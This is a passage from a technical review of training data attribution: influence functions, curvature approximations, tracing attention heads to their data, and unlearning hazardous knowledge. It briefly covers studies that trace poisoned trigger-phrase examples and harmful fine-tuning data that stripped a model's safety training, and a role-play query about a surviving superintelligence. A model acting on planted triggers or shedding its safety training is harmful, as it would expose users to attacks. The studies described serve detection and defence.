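Voting doesn't always help, though. It made cosine similarity, a third scoring method, worse on Mistral, and it lowered accuracy on some tasks with the other models. On Llama, no influence method clearly beat random removal. The best won 65% of its comparisons, and random removal won 64%. Many mislabelled examples there had high scores, so filtering by low scores left them in the data.

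The best layers also depend on what the scores are meant to find. Vitel and Chhabra also tested whether the scores could match test questions with training examples of the same kind, using three datasets of grammar and mathematics exercises. The best scores for Qwen and Mistral generally came from around layers 20 to 24. Most of these are in the last quarter of Qwen's 28 layers, whose attention layers were the worst group for filtering mislabelled data.

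### Learning a weight for each group

Instead of choosing some layers and discarding the rest, one can give every group of parameters its own weight. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, multiply each group's contribution by a learned number wⱼ, which cannot be negative:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ × gⱼ(query) · [K g(z)]ⱼ

Here g is the vector of gradient features, gⱼ is the part belonging to group j, and K is the identity matrix for a plain dot product or an approximate inverse curvature matrix for methods such as TRAK. The weights multiply only the query's features, so the researchers can compute K g(z) once for each training example and keep it fixed while they learn the weights.

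One experiment showed that groups of parameters differ in how well their gradients identify influential training images. Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on a collection of artworks using LoRA, divided the adapters into 128 groups, and scored the training images with each group alone. They evaluated each group by the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on different subsets of the data. Two blocks in the second half of the network did best, averaging 5.58 on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. Within blocks, the output matrices of the attention layers did better than the query, key and value matrices of the layers that connect the image to the text.

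Different parameter groups were also better at tracing different kinds of content. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 600 synthetic images, 200 each for subject, style and background. They then generated pictures that combined the three and checked whether the ten highest-scoring training images included the relevant ones. Style was easiest to trace through earlier layers, and background through particular attention matrices. This is more direct evidence of specialisation than an overall accuracy score, because the researchers knew which images had taught each subject, style and background. However, the test measures how well a group's gradients match related images, so it doesn't show whether that group generates the style or background.

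There is usually no list of correct influence scores to learn from, so the method starts from its own rankings. It treats the k highest-scoring training examples as if they were truly influential, and adjusts the weights to maximise

(average score of the top k) / (length of the vector of all scores)

It updates the top k as the weights change. Suppose k = 1 and there are four training examples. A group that gives them scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 achieves a ratio of 1, while a group that scores each of them 1 achieves a ratio of 0.5. Learning therefore favours the first group, which singles out one example. The objective does not directly measure whether that example is the right one.

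Li and colleagues report better attribution for image classifiers, language models and image generators. But the weighted score is harder to interpret as an amount of influence. If the curvature matrix and the straight-line approximation were exact, the correct weight for every group would be 1, and any other weights would distort the total. A learned weight of 2 could mean that a group's gradients are unusually reliable or that the approximation understates its contribution, so it doesn't mean that twice as much influence passed through the group.

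### Where influence lay in the 2023 language models

Grosse and colleagues used signed layer totals to locate influence in their 52-billion-parameter model. Each part of the network contributed roughly equally when averaged over queries. But for individual queries, the influence of the most influential training sequences was often concentrated in particular layers.

| Kind of query | Example | Where influence was concentrated |
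|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence from background knowledge | A statement about inflation | Upper layers |
| Reciting a memorised text | A quotation from Tolstoy | Upper layers |
| Mathematics and programming | A word problem, a binary search | Middle layers |
| Translation | English to Mandarin | Middle layers |
| Role-play by an AI assistant | A question about a misaligned superintelligence | Middle layers, with some in the lower and upper layers |

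They then ranked training sequences using only the lower, middle or upper layers. For the query about inflation, text that repeated the phrase "consumer price index" ranked higher when they used the lower or upper layers. The top sequence for the middle layers lacked that phrase but discussed other economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit. For the superintelligence query, whose answer mentioned surviving and thriving, texts with shared wording again ranked higher with the lower and upper layers, while texts with a related theme ranked higher with the middle layers.

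This pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it comes from people reading the top results for selected queries. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues searched only the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores for the whole network, so they could have missed sequences whose influence in one part was offset by opposite effects elsewhere. Both this pattern and the even average apply only to the MLP layers, since they left attention out of the calculation.

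The results show that a calculation limited to the final layers can mislead, because it would tend to find training text that shares words with the query and miss text related to it more abstractly.

### Weighting examples separately at each layer

Dixon and colleagues found a similar concentration in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their queries measure a concept, such as toxicity, rather than a single completion. Each query has a neutral prompt with two endings, only one of which expresses the concept. For example, a sentence about looking out of a window can end with a giraffe or a cloud. The measured quantity f is the difference between the two endings' average log-probabilities per token. They scale each query's gradient to length 1 before averaging, so that no single pair dominates the average.

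Dixon and colleagues found that layer totals from the middle of the network best distinguished toxic comments from neutral ones, and that using more than about 32 pairs of endings helped little. The middle-layer result is compatible with that of Grosse and colleagues in 2023, who found influence spread evenly across layers only after averaging over many kinds of query. Dixon and colleagues' concepts may resemble the more abstract of those queries. Their curvature estimate is rough, however, because they fitted it on only 100 Wikipedia extracts.

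For steering, they converted each layer's standardised totals into weights that add up to 1. They added these weights to the existing methods AcT, which fits the changes to a model's activations one layer at a time, and LinEAS, which learns the changes for all layers together. The table shows the share of continuations that a judging model rated toxic, followed by accuracy on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

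| Model | Method | Equal weights | Influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | No steering | 34.4%, 55.0% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | AcT | 8.3%, 52.4% | 3.1%, 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | LinEAS | 9.5%, 52.0% | 1.8%, 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No steering | 26.8%, 56.2% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AcT | 25.7%, 51.7% | 17.7%, 27.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LinEAS | 10.1%, 55.4% | 5.2%, 55.4% |

Influence weights reduced toxicity in all four comparisons. With LinEAS they did so without lowering MMLU accuracy, but with AcT they damaged the models' general abilities, especially Llama's.

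Influence weights did less well at making the models write about everyday objects. With AcT on Llama, 25% of texts mentioned the chosen object when all examples had equal weight, but only 3% did with influence weights, about the same as without steering. On Gemma, influence weights raised the share from 71% to 72%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 47% to 27%.

These comparisons support using influence to choose examples for LinEAS. They don't isolate the benefit of weighting examples differently at each layer, because they only test it against equal weights at every layer. A more direct test would compare it with using each example's total influence as its weight at every layer.

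### Tracing an attention head to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, start from a known component and look for the training data that formed it. They studied induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. To find an induction head, they measured how strongly each head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. They then calculated the influence of each training example on the head's behaviour:

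I(z) = −∇_h L(z)ᵀ Ĥ_h⁻¹ ∇_h f_probe

The subscript h restricts the gradients and the curvature to the head's own parameters, f_probe measures how well the head performs its function on a set of test sequences, and Ĥ_h is the EK-FAC approximation. The same method can be applied to a single neuron or another component if one can specify its parameters and measure its behaviour.

The calculation treats the rest of the network as fixed, so it can miss training examples that affect a head through other layers. Induction heads usually rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so an example could help an induction head form by improving the previous-token head first.

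Chen and colleagues tested the scores by changing the training data of four small Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They scored every training example from the period in which the heads form and selected the most influential, up to 10% of the total. In one experiment, they blocked these examples from contributing to the parameter updates, and in another, they inserted extra copies. As a control, they removed or repeated the same number of random examples.

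Removing the selected data made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating it made them form sooner. The random changes had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the scores found data that matters to the heads. It is weaker evidence that the influence passed through the heads' own weights, because the retraining changed the whole network and the data could have acted through other layers.

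The induction heads eventually became about equally strong in all these runs, so the selected examples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of total positive influence, but the heads still improved noticeably when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the examples. Many different examples seem able to teach this behaviour, so it would be wrong to attribute an induction head to a small set of texts.

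The most influential texts were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX documents, database records and one meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. Data selected for one induction head also strengthened other induction heads in the same model, while heads of other kinds had different influential examples. The scores therefore seem to identify data for a type of head more than for an individual head.

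Changing the induction heads in this way also changed in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, and the two rose and fell together. This supports the older hypothesis that induction heads help make in-context learning possible. But the researchers changed the training data, not just the heads, so repetitive text could also have improved in-context learning in other ways.

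Chen and colleagues then asked a language model to describe the patterns in the influential texts and write code to generate more such texts. The synthetic data made induction heads form sooner in models of every size tested, even though the patterns came from the smallest model. They also calculated scores for OLMo-2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters, but only inspected the top-scoring texts because retraining these models would have taken too much compute. The experimental evidence therefore covers models of up to 160 million parameters.

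### One block used several times

In a looped transformer, the same block of layers runs several times before the model produces an answer. A weight's location doesn't show in which pass it mattered, because the same weight can help process the question in the first pass and refine the answer in the last. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) divides the influence score among the passes.

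Their method, Step-Decomposed Influence, uses the fact that the gradient of a shared weight is a sum of contributions from each pass. Let φ_t(q) be the contribution of pass t to the gradient for the query q. The score for that pass is

I_t(z, q) = Σ_c η_c ∇L(z, θ_c) · φ_t(q, θ_c)

where c runs over saved checkpoints and η_c is the learning rate. Adding up the passes gives exactly the TracIn score for the shared block, and no curvature matrix is necessary. Kaissis and colleagues use TracIn's usual sign, so a positive score means that training on z lowers the query's loss. The TracIn formula given earlier has a minus sign because it estimates the change in f itself.

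The division again involves a choice. Suppose a block with one weight runs twice, and the learning rate is 1. The two passes contribute +3 and −3 to the query's gradient, and +1 each to the training example's gradient.

| Split | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the query's passes | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| By the training example's passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary TracIn score of zero would make the training example look irrelevant. Splitting the score by the query's passes shows two large effects that cancel, which splitting by the training example's passes hides. Kaissis and colleagues normally split by the query's passes, and also define a table with one score for each pair of training and query passes.

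Storing a full gradient for every pass would take a lot of memory, so they compress each one during backpropagation. For a model with 135 million parameters, they store 2,048 numbers for each of 48 matrices and vectors, or about a thousandth of the full gradient. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of values stored. Since the method compresses each matrix separately, one could also split each pass's score by matrix.

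Kaissis and colleagues applied the method to models trained to solve parity problems and Sudoku puzzles, and to a looped language model with 330 million parameters. In the parity task, the scores recovered the step-by-step procedure the model had learned. In Sudoku, the scores linked the benefit of running more passes to influence in the later passes. In the language model, influence grew by a roughly constant factor from pass to pass, which they interpret as a sign that the model represents its own progress through the loop. Backpropagating repeatedly through the same block can also make gradients grow or shrink by a roughly constant factor, so the growth alone is weak evidence for that interpretation.

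## How accurate are the scores, and does changing the chosen parameters change the behaviour?

Researchers usually check an influence score by removing the training example, retraining the model and measuring how much its output on the query changes. Scores for deep networks often fail this check, and researchers disagree about whether the scores or the check is at fault. Resolving that disagreement would not show whether a score's layer totals identify the right weights.

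### Fragility in deep networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with retraining on networks of increasing size. They began with an iris-flower classifier small enough to compute the exact Hessian, so the errors could not come from approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the highest curvature of the loss rose with depth.

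The next experiments used image classifiers. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, using its 40 most influential training images.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
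| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Accuracy mostly falls with depth, but weight decay is not a dependable remedy. On CIFAR-10, three of the five networks did better without it.

The correlation also depends on which examples are chosen. On the small convolutional network, the kind Koh and Liang had tested, it varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92. It was much lower for training images around the 30th percentile of influence than for those at the top. Scores in the middle of the range lie close together, so small errors can change their order.

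The ImageNet result is the worst and the hardest to interpret. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on 1.2 million images, picked two test images and retrained without each of the 50 most influential training images. The correlations were below 0.15. But when they trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect as large as 0.679, so the retrained models were a poor standard for judging the scores. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead.

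In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also re-examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the scores. They considered the cause of the fragility unclear.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues argue that retraining is the wrong standard, because the scores approximate the response of a model that has to stay close to the one already trained. They call this response the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If training stopped at parameters θₛ, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

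(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to their current values. Dᵢ, the Bregman divergence for example i, is the loss as a function of the outputs minus its tangent at the current outputs. It is zero at the current outputs and grows as the outputs move away from them. For the loss ½(output − target)², it is half the squared distance between the new output and the old one, and does not depend on the target. For cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions.

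The second term changes the weight of the example z, with ε = −1/N for a deletion. The third is the damping penalty.

When ε is zero, the minimum is at θₛ, even if training stopped early, so any movement is a response to z. Retraining also continues the unfinished training, so movement can come from that too. Suppose training of the four-number model stops at θₛ = 3 instead of 4, with no damping.

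| Example dropped | Change after retraining to the minimum | Change according to the PBRF | Change according to the influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +1.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 3 | +1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −2.33 | −1.75 |

Finishing the training adds 1.33 to every value in the retraining column. The influence function's estimates are still only three-quarters of each PBRF change because it uses the old curvature.

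In this model, the extra 1.33 is the same for every example, so it doesn't change the ranking. In a deep network, further training can shift the loss on a query unpredictably, as it did on ImageNet, and this shift can easily obscure the effect of one example.

Bae and colleagues split the distance between retraining and a computed influence score into five parts, by changing one thing at a time.

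| Change to the calculation | Name of the resulting difference |
|---|---|
| Retrain from the trained parameters, not the original random ones | Warm-start gap |
| Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with the term that preserves current outputs | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation, and the loss with a quadratic one | Linearisation error |
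| Solve the resulting equations approximately | Solver error |

The first three changes lead from retraining to the PBRF, and the last two lead from the PBRF to the score. Bae and colleagues measured each part by deleting 20 random training examples one at a time and comparing the models' outputs at each stage. The tasks ranged from regression to language modelling with a two-layer transformer. All five parts were small for logistic regression, but for the neural networks the first three were much larger than the last two. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for the transformer, which they stopped training after ten epochs because it began to overfit.

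They also computed rank correlations between influence scores and three possible standards on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are uncertain because there were so few deletions, but the PBRF has the advantage in every row. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. Weight decay shrank all five parts. Damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Deleting more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error.

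This explanation of the low correlations is convincing, but it doesn't make the scores better at predicting what happens if a developer removes an example and retrains from scratch. For locating a behaviour, though, the PBRF seems the more relevant standard, because the aim is to explain the weights of one particular network, and retraining could put the same behaviour in different weights.

### Checking EK-FAC against the PBRF

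The 2023 paper that brought EK-FAC to language models tested it against the PBRF. For small regression and image networks, the PBRF was computed directly for 500 random training examples and ten test examples. EK-FAC correlated with it about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than a gradient dot product. The result was similar for five queries on an 810-million-parameter language model. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked as most influential for that model clearly shared words with the query, while the top sequences from the dot product had no noticeable connection to it.

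This check covers only the smallest of their four language models. They also had to approximate the PBRF with many steps of ordinary training, because they could not be confident of solving for it accurately in a large model. Some of the top-ranked sequences looked irrelevant, typically those whose influence came from only a few tokens. They flagged these sequences as spurious but left open whether the high rankings reflect errors in the method or real influence.

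### Negative results on language models

Li and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, the study of LoRA adapters mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on datasets where they knew which examples should matter, and tested whether influence scores ranked those examples first.

The first task was to find the harmful training data behind a fine-tuned model's harmful reply. The fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful instructions and answers with ordinary ones. The second task was to match a test question with training examples of the same category, in datasets of emotions, grammatical transformations and arithmetic. The third was to find poisoned examples that shared a trigger phrase with the test prompt.

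The baseline was representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama2-7B was of the expected kind.

| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the set | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 25% of the set | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
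| Harmful data, 8% of the set | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions, 5 categories | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar, 10 categories | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, 10 categories | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned data, 1 trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned data, 5 triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

The harmful-data task is a strong test because the harmful examples changed the model. Attacks succeeded on 0.48% of prompts after fine-tuning on ordinary data alone, and on 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture. The other tasks assume that examples of the same category are the most influential, which may not be true. But Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by similarity gave better models, so the influence methods seem to have missed useful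 data.

Representation similarity also performed poorly when harmful examples made up 8% of the dataset. Its 20 top-ranked examples included only about half of the 20 harmful ones on Llama2-7B and 16% of them on Mistral-7B.

One of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer for the poor results is that the curvature correction has little effect. If most directions are flat, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/λ in nearly all of them, so the influence score becomes a rescaled gradient dot product. This is consistent with the near-identical results for LiSSA and the dot product.

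However, a few curved directions can still matter a lot. Training gradients tend to lie in those directions, since the Gauss-Newton Hessian is built from similar gradients. In the GPT2-small comparison described earlier, including curvature made the scores much more accurate. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so their results may apply more to LiSSA and DataInf on adapters than to curvature in general.

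Another explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. The accuracy of the influence methods was low and unstable across checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate. The PBRF does not require a converged model, but this helps little if the gradients at a checkpoint carry too little information about the example.

The most fundamental explanation in "Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?" is that changes in parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour. The paper measures the distance between the parameters of differently fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B, and the difference in how often attacks on them succeeded.

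| Models compared | Difference in attack success | Distance between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original and benign | 0.24 points | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful | 90.71 points | 0.13 |
| Original and mixed | 90.24 points | 0.11 |
| Harmful and mixed | 0.47 points | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the parameters no further than fine-tuning on ordinary data, but it removed the model's safety training. Parameters also kept moving after the losses and the model's performance had levelled off.

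This result is much stronger evidence against locating a behaviour by finding the weights that moved furthest than it is against influence scores. An influence score multiplies each weight's movement by the slope of f, so it depends on the direction of the movement as well as its size.

### Retraining without the influential sentences

Dai and colleagues had much more success in their October 2026 study of grammar, in which they removed large groups of examples. They used the scores described earlier, for 15 grammatical phenomena in five small language models they had trained on Wikipedia.

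The queries were pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. For example, "themselves" is correct and "herself" is wrong in a sentence about most adults noticing something about their own group. Accuracy on such pairs jumps between right and wrong and so has no useful gradient. Dai and colleagues therefore used a smooth loss based on the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one:

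loss = −log(1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ))

The loss is most sensitive to pairs that the model gets wrong. It was averaged over several hundred pairs for each phenomenon, and each sentence's influence was divided by a measure of its gradient's size so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

They then set aside sentences that directly contain the phenomenon, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained from scratch with the same initial weights, data order and settings. For comparison, they retrained without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and similar word frequency and, separately, without the 60,000 that shared the most distinctive words with the queries.

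Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new pairs more than removing the random ones, for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences with similar words lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Removing 60,000 sentences that directly contain the phenomenon also lowered it less, for the five phenomena where this was possible.

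The effects were also fairly specific. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3 points. Many of the removed sentences had a related structure. For the "themselves" example, one removed sentence is about several of ESPN's personalities also portraying themselves.

This is strong evidence that influence scores can find training data that matters, even when tested by retraining from scratch. It doesn't contradict the low correlations for single deletions, because removing 60,000 sentences has a measurable effect where removing one usually does not, and because the experiment tested only whether the scores could identify a useful group. Dai and colleagues say that it does not validate the predicted size of each effect.

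The comparison with Li and colleagues is less direct, because Dai and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of 67 million parameters, while Li and colleagues used other approximations on adapters in models a hundred times larger. The grammar study also compared influence with word overlap rather than representation similarity, the baseline that did so well in the earlier tests. Some of the largest drops were for phenomena the models had barely learned, where even a small change in the data may shift their preferences.

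### From the right data to the right weights

All the experiments above test total scores. A total can be correct even when the calculation assigns its parts to the wrong weights, as in the earlier two-input example, where K-FAC swapped the shares of two weights and left their sum unchanged. Testing whether the scores locate the responsible weights requires changing the weights themselves.

Influence functions suggest an edit directly, since they estimate how the parameters would move if certain examples lost their weight. To unlearn a forget set F, one adds up those movements and applies them in a single step:

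θ_new = θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L(z, θ*), summed over the examples z in F

*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why this one-step influence unlearning works poorly for language models. The method requires computation for the inverse Hessian, and it loses accuracy by approximating that inverse and by assuming the model responds linearly to the deletion. Researchers had mostly used it on small models and vision tasks, and even there it was not the best method.

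The error from the straight-line approximation grows with the size of the forget set. According to the formula, removing both 3 and 10 from the four-number example should change the estimate by −1.25. The actual change is −2.5, because the mean falls from 4 to 1.5 when only 1 and 2 remain.

SOUL takes many small steps instead. At each step it divides a running average of the gradient by an estimate of the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and limits how far any one weight can move. It raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the data to be retained. Jia and colleagues combined it with the three unlearning objectives used in the WAGLE experiments and compared it with an ordinary optimiser on LLaMA2-7B. The figures are accuracies on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors.

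| Objective and optimiser | Facts to forget | Facts to retain | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.25% | 85.75% | 89% |
| GradDiff, ordinary | 72.75% | 76.50% | 71% |
| GradDiff, SOUL | 10.25% | 72.25% | 78% |
| PO, ordinary | 37.00% | 82.75% | 90% |
| PO, SOUL | 28.75% | 82.75% | 90% |
| NPO, ordinary | 16.00% | 80.75% | 85% |
| NPO, SOUL | 16.00% | 81.25% | 89% |

SOUL made the largest difference with GradDiff, although the resulting model answered one question about an author it was trained to forget with only a row of opening brackets. Jia and colleagues also report that the one-step version did not forget well enough on TOFU. These results support using curvature to decide how far each weight should move, but they don't test whether it can locate the responsible parameters, because the method does not select a part of the network to edit.

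### Gauss-Newton unlearning

The diagonal used by SOUL ignores interactions between weights. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, replace it with K-FAC or EK-FAC. Their method, K-FADE, looks for the change δ that raises the forget loss as much as possible for a fixed change in the model's outputs on the retained data. As in the earlier Fisher formula, that change is about ½δᵀGδ, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian for the retained data. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the best small step is

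δ = α G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

The square root makes every step use the same budget, since δᵀGδ = α² whatever the gradient is.

For example, suppose the forget loss has a slope of 1 with respect to each of two weights, but the curvature on the retained data is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Ordinary gradient ascent moves both weights equally, while K-FADE moves the second 100 times as far as the first. For the same budget, K-FADE raises the forget loss about five times as much as gradient ascent.

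The example also shows why a successful edit can be misleading about where a behaviour is located. Both weights affect the unwanted behaviour equally, but K-FADE changes the second because the model's performance on the retained data hardly depends on it.

McKinney and colleagues tested K-FADE on Zephyr-7B-β with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They took four steps to suppress knowledge of biology and four to suppress knowledge of computer security. They refitted EK-FAC each time and changed only MLP weights in layers 3 to 6. They compared the result with RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on the forget set, and ELM, which trains the model to steer away from the unwanted text.

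| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous computer security | MMLU | Fluency out of 10 | Change in ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The last column is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence per token over replies to 30,000 everyday instructions. All three methods brought accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, but K-FADE changed ordinary replies the least. It still damaged some related abilities, and the model produced gibberish on certain texts about viruses, genetics, hacking or computer security.

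These are thorough checks of unrelated abilities, and they show that changing four layers is enough to suppress the behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that the knowledge was in those layers. McKinney and colleagues restricted the edit to those layers to limit side effects, not because influence scores had located the knowledge there, and this comparison does not test K-FADE on other layers.

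A single K-FADE step gave a better combination of forgetting and retained ability on TOFU than existing methods, unlike the one-step result in SOUL. The two steps have the same basic form, so the earlier failure may have been due more to the curvature approximation or the step size than to taking only one step.

Further fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, although reapplying the same weight change often restored much of its effect. If a little training brings a behaviour back, the edit may have blocked access to the knowledge without removing it from the weights that hold it.

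### Where a behaviour sits and where an edit works

Even an edit that changes the behaviour exactly as intended may not show where the information is stored. Suppose a network computes w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 3 learned in training and w₂ = 1. Setting either weight to zero removes the behaviour, although only w₁ stores the learned value. An edit can work anywhere along the path from the stored information to the output.

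In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared edits to facts in language models with causal tracing, which locates a fact by restoring internal activations after corrupting the input. The layers where tracing located a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit. Causal tracing is not an influence method, but the result is a reason not to treat a successful edit as proof of where a behaviour is located, or a failed edit as proof that it is located elsewhere.

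Restricting an edit to some parameters also changes how large the edit should be. In the earlier example with H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and training gradient r = (1, 1), giving the training example more weight moves both parameters by −1/3 per unit of weight. If only parameter 1 can move, it moves by −1/2 per unit instead, because parameter 2 no longer makes part of the adjustment. Copying parameter 1's part of the full update would therefore make the edit too small. A test that edits one block should recompute the update with all other parameters held fixed.

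### A fair test of location

A fair test compares the block with the highest influence score against other blocks of the same size. Random blocks show how much of the effect comes from editing any block of that size. Blocks with the largest gradients show whether the influence calculation improves on a much simpler measure. The edits should be matched in strength, such as by producing an equal change in outputs on retained data, or one block could show a larger effect simply because the researchers changed it more.

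The test also has to measure the model's other abilities. In the invented results below, the model initially scores 80% on the behaviour to be removed and 60% on everything else.

| Block edited | Behaviour to be removed | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Highest influence | 20% | 58% |
| Largest gradients | 22% | 35% |
| Random, average of 20 | 70% | 57% |

These results would favour the influence score, because editing the gradient-chosen block also removes the behaviour but damages everything else, and editing a random block does little. If editing random blocks also reduced the behaviour to 20% with little damage, the block chosen by influence score would still be a place where an edit works, but no better than a random one.

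None of the edits described so far meets all these conditions. WAGLE selected most of the network's weights and was only slightly better at forgetting than a random selection. The experiments with Weight-Adjusted Gradients did not test whether deleting a model's "mathematics" weights left its coding ability intact. The attention-head experiments changed the training data and let the whole network's weights adjust, including those in the heads.

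A stronger test would use two behaviours and two blocks. If editing block A removes arithmetic but not translation, and editing block B does the reverse, general damage to the model can't explain both results. The test should also use new prompts, since an edit might suppress the behaviour only for the wording of the queries used to choose the block.

Testing every candidate is feasible when the candidates are blocks of whole layers. McKinney and colleagues ran their WMDP edit on a single H100 GPU, and a 32-layer model has only 29 sets of four consecutive layers. Researchers could apply the same edit to each set, with the same budget, and check whether it removes the behaviour with the least damage in the sets with the highest influence scores.
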